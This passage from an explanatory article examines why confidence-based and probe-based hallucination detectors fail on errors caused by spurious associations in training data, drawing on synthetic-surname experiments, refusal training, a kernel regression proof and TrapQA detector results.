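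Even if all three steps pointed to the same association, they wouldn't prove that the passages about penguins on ice had created the feature. A more direct test would train a small model twice from scratch, once on the full text and once with those passages replaced by unrelated ones of the same length. If only the first model chose sea ice for African penguins, and the result recurred across several training runs, the passages would very probably be the cause in that model. A much larger model might still have learned its answer differently.

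## Why confidence does not reveal these errors

Tracing an error takes a lot of work, and it can't start until someone knows the answer is wrong. A program can help find wrong answers by flagging those the model is less sure of. This often works when the model lacks a fact and has to guess. It works much less well when the answer comes from an association, because a strong association also makes the model confident.

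In the invented scores for the nesting question, totals of 3.0 for "ice" and 2.5 for "beach" gave "ice" a probability of 62%. Ten sampled answers would all be "ice" less than 1% of the time, so disagreement among them would almost always show the model's uncertainty. Without the contribution from "African penguin", the totals are 3.0 and 0.5, which raises the probability of "ice" to 92%. All ten answers would then be "ice" about 45% of the time. "Ice" is equally wrong in both cases, despite the model's higher confidence in the second.

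### Four kinds of detector

Researchers mostly look for wrong answers in four ways:

- **Low probability.** The detector combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A common measure is perplexity, $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_i\right)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. It is high when the model gave its own words low probabilities.
- **Disagreement.** The model answers the same question several times with some randomness. Semantic entropy, one measure of disagreement, groups answers with the same meaning and rises as they spread over more groups.
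- **Self-rated confidence.** The user asks the model how sure it is, or asks whether its answer is true and records the probability of "True".
- **Internal activations.** A small classifier, called a probe, learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using the vectors inside the model. (These probes have nothing to do with the yes-or-no questions that TrapQA calls probes.)

Each method gives every answer a score for how suspicious it is. To compare methods, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC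 is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores answers at random has 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff the user sets for flagging answers or on the share of answers that are wrong.

### Surnames that predict birthplaces

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created an association whose strength they could set. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. With probability $\rho$, the surname determined an attribute. Otherwise, a program picked the attribute at random from all $K$ possible values. The chance that someone has the usual value for their surname is therefore

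$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}.$$

With 100 possible cities, this is 1% when $\rho = 0$ and 90.1% when $\rho = 0.9$. The design imitates real patterns, such as the link between surnames ending in "kov" and Russian birthplaces.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on 50 descriptions of each of the first 10,000 people, then on questions and answers about half of them. For the detection test, they created strangers by changing the middle names of 2,000 people from the training text and keeping their surnames. The models named a birthplace for everyone, and the detectors had to separate answers about known people from answers about strangers.

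The five detectors were perplexity, two measures of how widely the model spread its next-token probabilities, a score based on attention, and a probe. Some worked well when surnames predicted nothing. Their performance fell sharply as $\rho$ rose, and most were of little use at 0.9. The same thing happened with SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model that the researchers trained further on the invented people. As $\rho$ rose, the models also gave strangers the usual birthplace for their surname more often, so they were evidently basing their answers on the surname.

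The wording of a question can have the same effect as a surname. In another version, Wang and colleagues linked one attribute, such as profession, to a fixed question template. Perplexity had an AUROC of about 1.0 without the link, but its AUROC fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

The strangers have no true birthplace, so the models' answers about them are unfounded but not false. If the strangers came from the same population as everyone else, the surname would give the right city about 90% of the time at $\rho = 0.9$, and high confidence would be reasonable. So the experiment shows that the detectors can't tell a remembered fact from a good guess. That is still a serious weakness, because a user who relied on them would have no warning about the roughly 10% of answers that would be wrong.

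### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to decline questions it can't answer. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about people who weren't described in the training data. They then tested whether the models still answered questions about people who were described there, and whether they declined questions about new people who weren't.

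Both abilities declined as $\rho$ rose. Nearly all the lost accuracy on known people came from "I don't know" responses rather than wrong answers. The models therefore refused more questions about known people and fewer about unknown people, as expected if the surname made the two groups harder to distinguish.

Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* calls such errors "immune to model scaling" in its abstract, but models this small don't support such a broad conclusion.

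Cheang and colleagues found a similar problem with real facts. They trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions it had answered wrongly. One set of training questions had errors driven by an association with the subject, and the other had errors without one. The model learned to refuse 82% of new questions of the same kind when trained on errors without an association, but only 33% when trained on errors driven by one. The researchers think this is because errors without an association produce similar vectors inside the model, which give it a common pattern to learn, while the vectors for errors driven by an association vary from subject to subject, as they do for correct answers.

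Even the more successful training had a cost, since the model also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

### Real questions, grouped by shared articles

In real training text, nobody can set $\rho$. Wang and colleagues instead estimated the strength of associations from Wikipedia. For two names or terms $a$ and $b$, they computed the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(a,b) = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention at least one}}.$$

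Unlike PMI, Jaccard similarity is always low when one term is much rarer than the other. In the invented penguin corpus, "penguin" and "ice" have a Jaccard similarity of 400/20,600, or about 0.019. "African penguin" and "beach" have a higher PMI, but their Jaccard similarity is only 16/20,004, or 0.0008.

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that each have one correct answer. GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B answered every question ten times. The researchers took each model's most common answer, computed its similarity to the names and terms in the question, and sorted the questions into five groups.

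The models rated their confidence higher in the groups with more similarity, and their ten answers agreed more often. With GPT-OSS and Qwen, the researchers could also run the detectors that need token probabilities or internal activations. All of these did worse as similarity rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most similarity.

The rise in confidence is weaker evidence than the decline in detection. Kang and Choi found that models recall a fact more easily when its subject and answer often appear together, so answers in the top group are probably right more often, and some of the extra confidence may be deserved. A larger share of right answers wouldn't by itself lower AUROC. But the decline in detection comes from the two open models, so the evidence about GPT-5 is more limited than the paper's abstract suggests. Jaccard similarity also doesn't distinguish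 spurious associations from valid ones, and the questions in the top group may differ from the rest in other ways.

One of the questions is which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery.

| Term in the question | Similarity to the Association for Computing Machinery (wrong) | Similarity to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (right) |
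|---|---|---|
| "computer scientist" | 0.0785 | 0.0099 |
| "Sarita Vikram Adve" | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

"Computer scientist" is about eight times as similar to the wrong society as to the right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that this general association overrode a specific fact about Adve, which the model had very likely seen in training. But her name is also more similar to the wrong society, so none of these counts favours the right answer. They also don't report asking the model about the fact separately, so the model may never have learned it. A simple test would be to delete "computer scientist" from the question, since her name already identifies her. If the model then gave the right answer, the deleted words would be the likely cause of the error.

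### Why a model that generalises is confident about exceptions

A model that has learned that penguins live near ice can use this to answer questions about penguin species it has never read about. It will usually be right, but it will be just as confident about the species that don't live near ice. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this argument for a much simpler kind of model.

In their proof, every question is a point on a sphere, similar questions are close together, and every answer is either +1 or −1. In one part of the sphere, the answer follows a pattern 99% of the time. In another part, each answer is like a coin toss, so the model can only memorise it. Where the pattern favours +1, the average answer is

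$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98,$$

and where the answers are like coin tosses, the average is 0. The model outputs a single number. Its sign is the answer, and its distance from zero is the model's confidence. The detector flags any answer whose confidence is below a fixed cutoff.

A model can reproduce every training example exactly and still predict new cases well. With enough data, such a model's output for a new question approaches the average answer to similar questions. Its confidence is therefore close to 0 for new coin tosses, which the detector flags, but close to 0.98 wherever the pattern applies. Any cutoff below 0.98 misses the one new case in 100 that breaks the pattern, and raising the cutoff above 0.98 to catch that case would also flag the other 99.

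A model could avoid this by memorising each training example and outputting zero for everything else. New questions would then be easy to detect, but the model would have learned nothing it could apply to them.

The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that there are only two possible answers, that the questions are spread evenly over the sphere, and that the average answer changes smoothly from one region to another. The model uses kernel regression, which predicts an answer from the training examples most similar to the question. The result extends to neural networks only if they are extremely wide and their measure of similarity stays fixed during training, conditions that practical language models don't meet exactly. A small neural network showed the same decline in detection, but on the same artificial task.

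The proof also covers only questions that were not in the training data. The model answers questions from the training data correctly, even when the right answer breaks the pattern. The proof could therefore explain confident mistakes about an unfamiliar penguin, but not mistakes about facts in the training data.

### Confident errors in practice

A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it has learned the correct one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) both set a cutoff for high certainty and measured the share of such errors above it, which was 10% to 40% in the first study and 9% to 43% in the second. Both also found that correct answers were more certain overall, so confidence is somewhat informative, but it misses many of these errors.

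Tan, Sun and colleagues studied errors that a model repeats (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025). They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's main answer. The table shows AUROC for their tests of Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, beside Cheang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B.

| Detector | Cheang: errors without an association | Cheang: associated errors | Tan: errors that vary | Tan: self-consistent errors |
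|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" | not tested | not tested | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | not tested | not tested | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy was bound to score low because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. The other detectors don't measure agreement directly, so their lower scores are more informative. Probes did best on both kinds of difficult error, but they still did much worse than on the easier ones.

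Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training text may cause self-consistent errors, but they did not establish the cause.

High confidence in a wrong answer is not evidence that a spurious association produced it, because confident errors can have other causes. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) considers random facts, which have no pattern for a model to learn. It argues that confident errors still arise because a model has to separate a limited set of facts from everything else.

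A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues had another model read the answer and added a probe trained on that model's activations, the AUROC for these errors in the table rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model would probably help less with the nesting question, since most developers train their models on much the same writing about penguins.

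### Detectors on the TrapQA scientists

In some TrapQA questions, the model can state the facts that decide the answer when asked for them separately. These questions can be used to test whether the usual detectors catch errors that a model makes despite knowing the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues first looked at how confident models said they were when choosing between two scientists. The table shows the models' average self-rated confidence out of 100.

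| Model | Reasoning | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 88.1 | 74.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 97.4 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 99.2 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 91.1 | 81.4 |

Most models were less confident when they were wrong, but DeepSeek without reasoning showed no difference. With high reasoning, Gemini was more confident in its wrong answers than Claude was in its right ones, so a single confidence cutoff would not work for both.

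The researchers then tested other detectors on answers from a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They reported AUROC for all questions and for only the questions where the model had learned both deciding facts.

| Detector | All questions | Both facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncertainty methods | 0.528 to 0.580 | 0.518 to 0.593 |
| Three methods using internal activations | 0.569 to 0.657 | 0.573 to 0.730 |
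| Evidence check, one-sided | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| Evidence check, contrastive | 0.987 | 0.926 |

The uncertainty methods, including semantic entropy, were only slightly better than chance at detecting errors, and the methods using internal activations did a little better. Five of the six methods that used no evidence scored slightly higher on questions where the model knew both facts, so knowledge of the facts doesn't explain the poor detection.

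The evidence checks scored far higher than the other six methods, but they also had more information. The other methods used only the model's answers and internal signals. The evidence checks received the scientists' full profiles after the model had answered, which contain the information needed to answer the question. In the Witten and Einstein example, a checker can use the two profiles to confirm that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics and Witten didn't. The score of 0.987 therefore measures how well a program can check an answer against a reliable source, not how well it can recognise a mistake without one.

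The profiles would probably have helped the model itself too, as they helped the larger models in the main TrapQA test. An evidence check is still useful for reviewing answers a model has already given. A checker could use an article on where African penguins breed to reject "sea ice", however confident the model was, but it would first have to find the right article.
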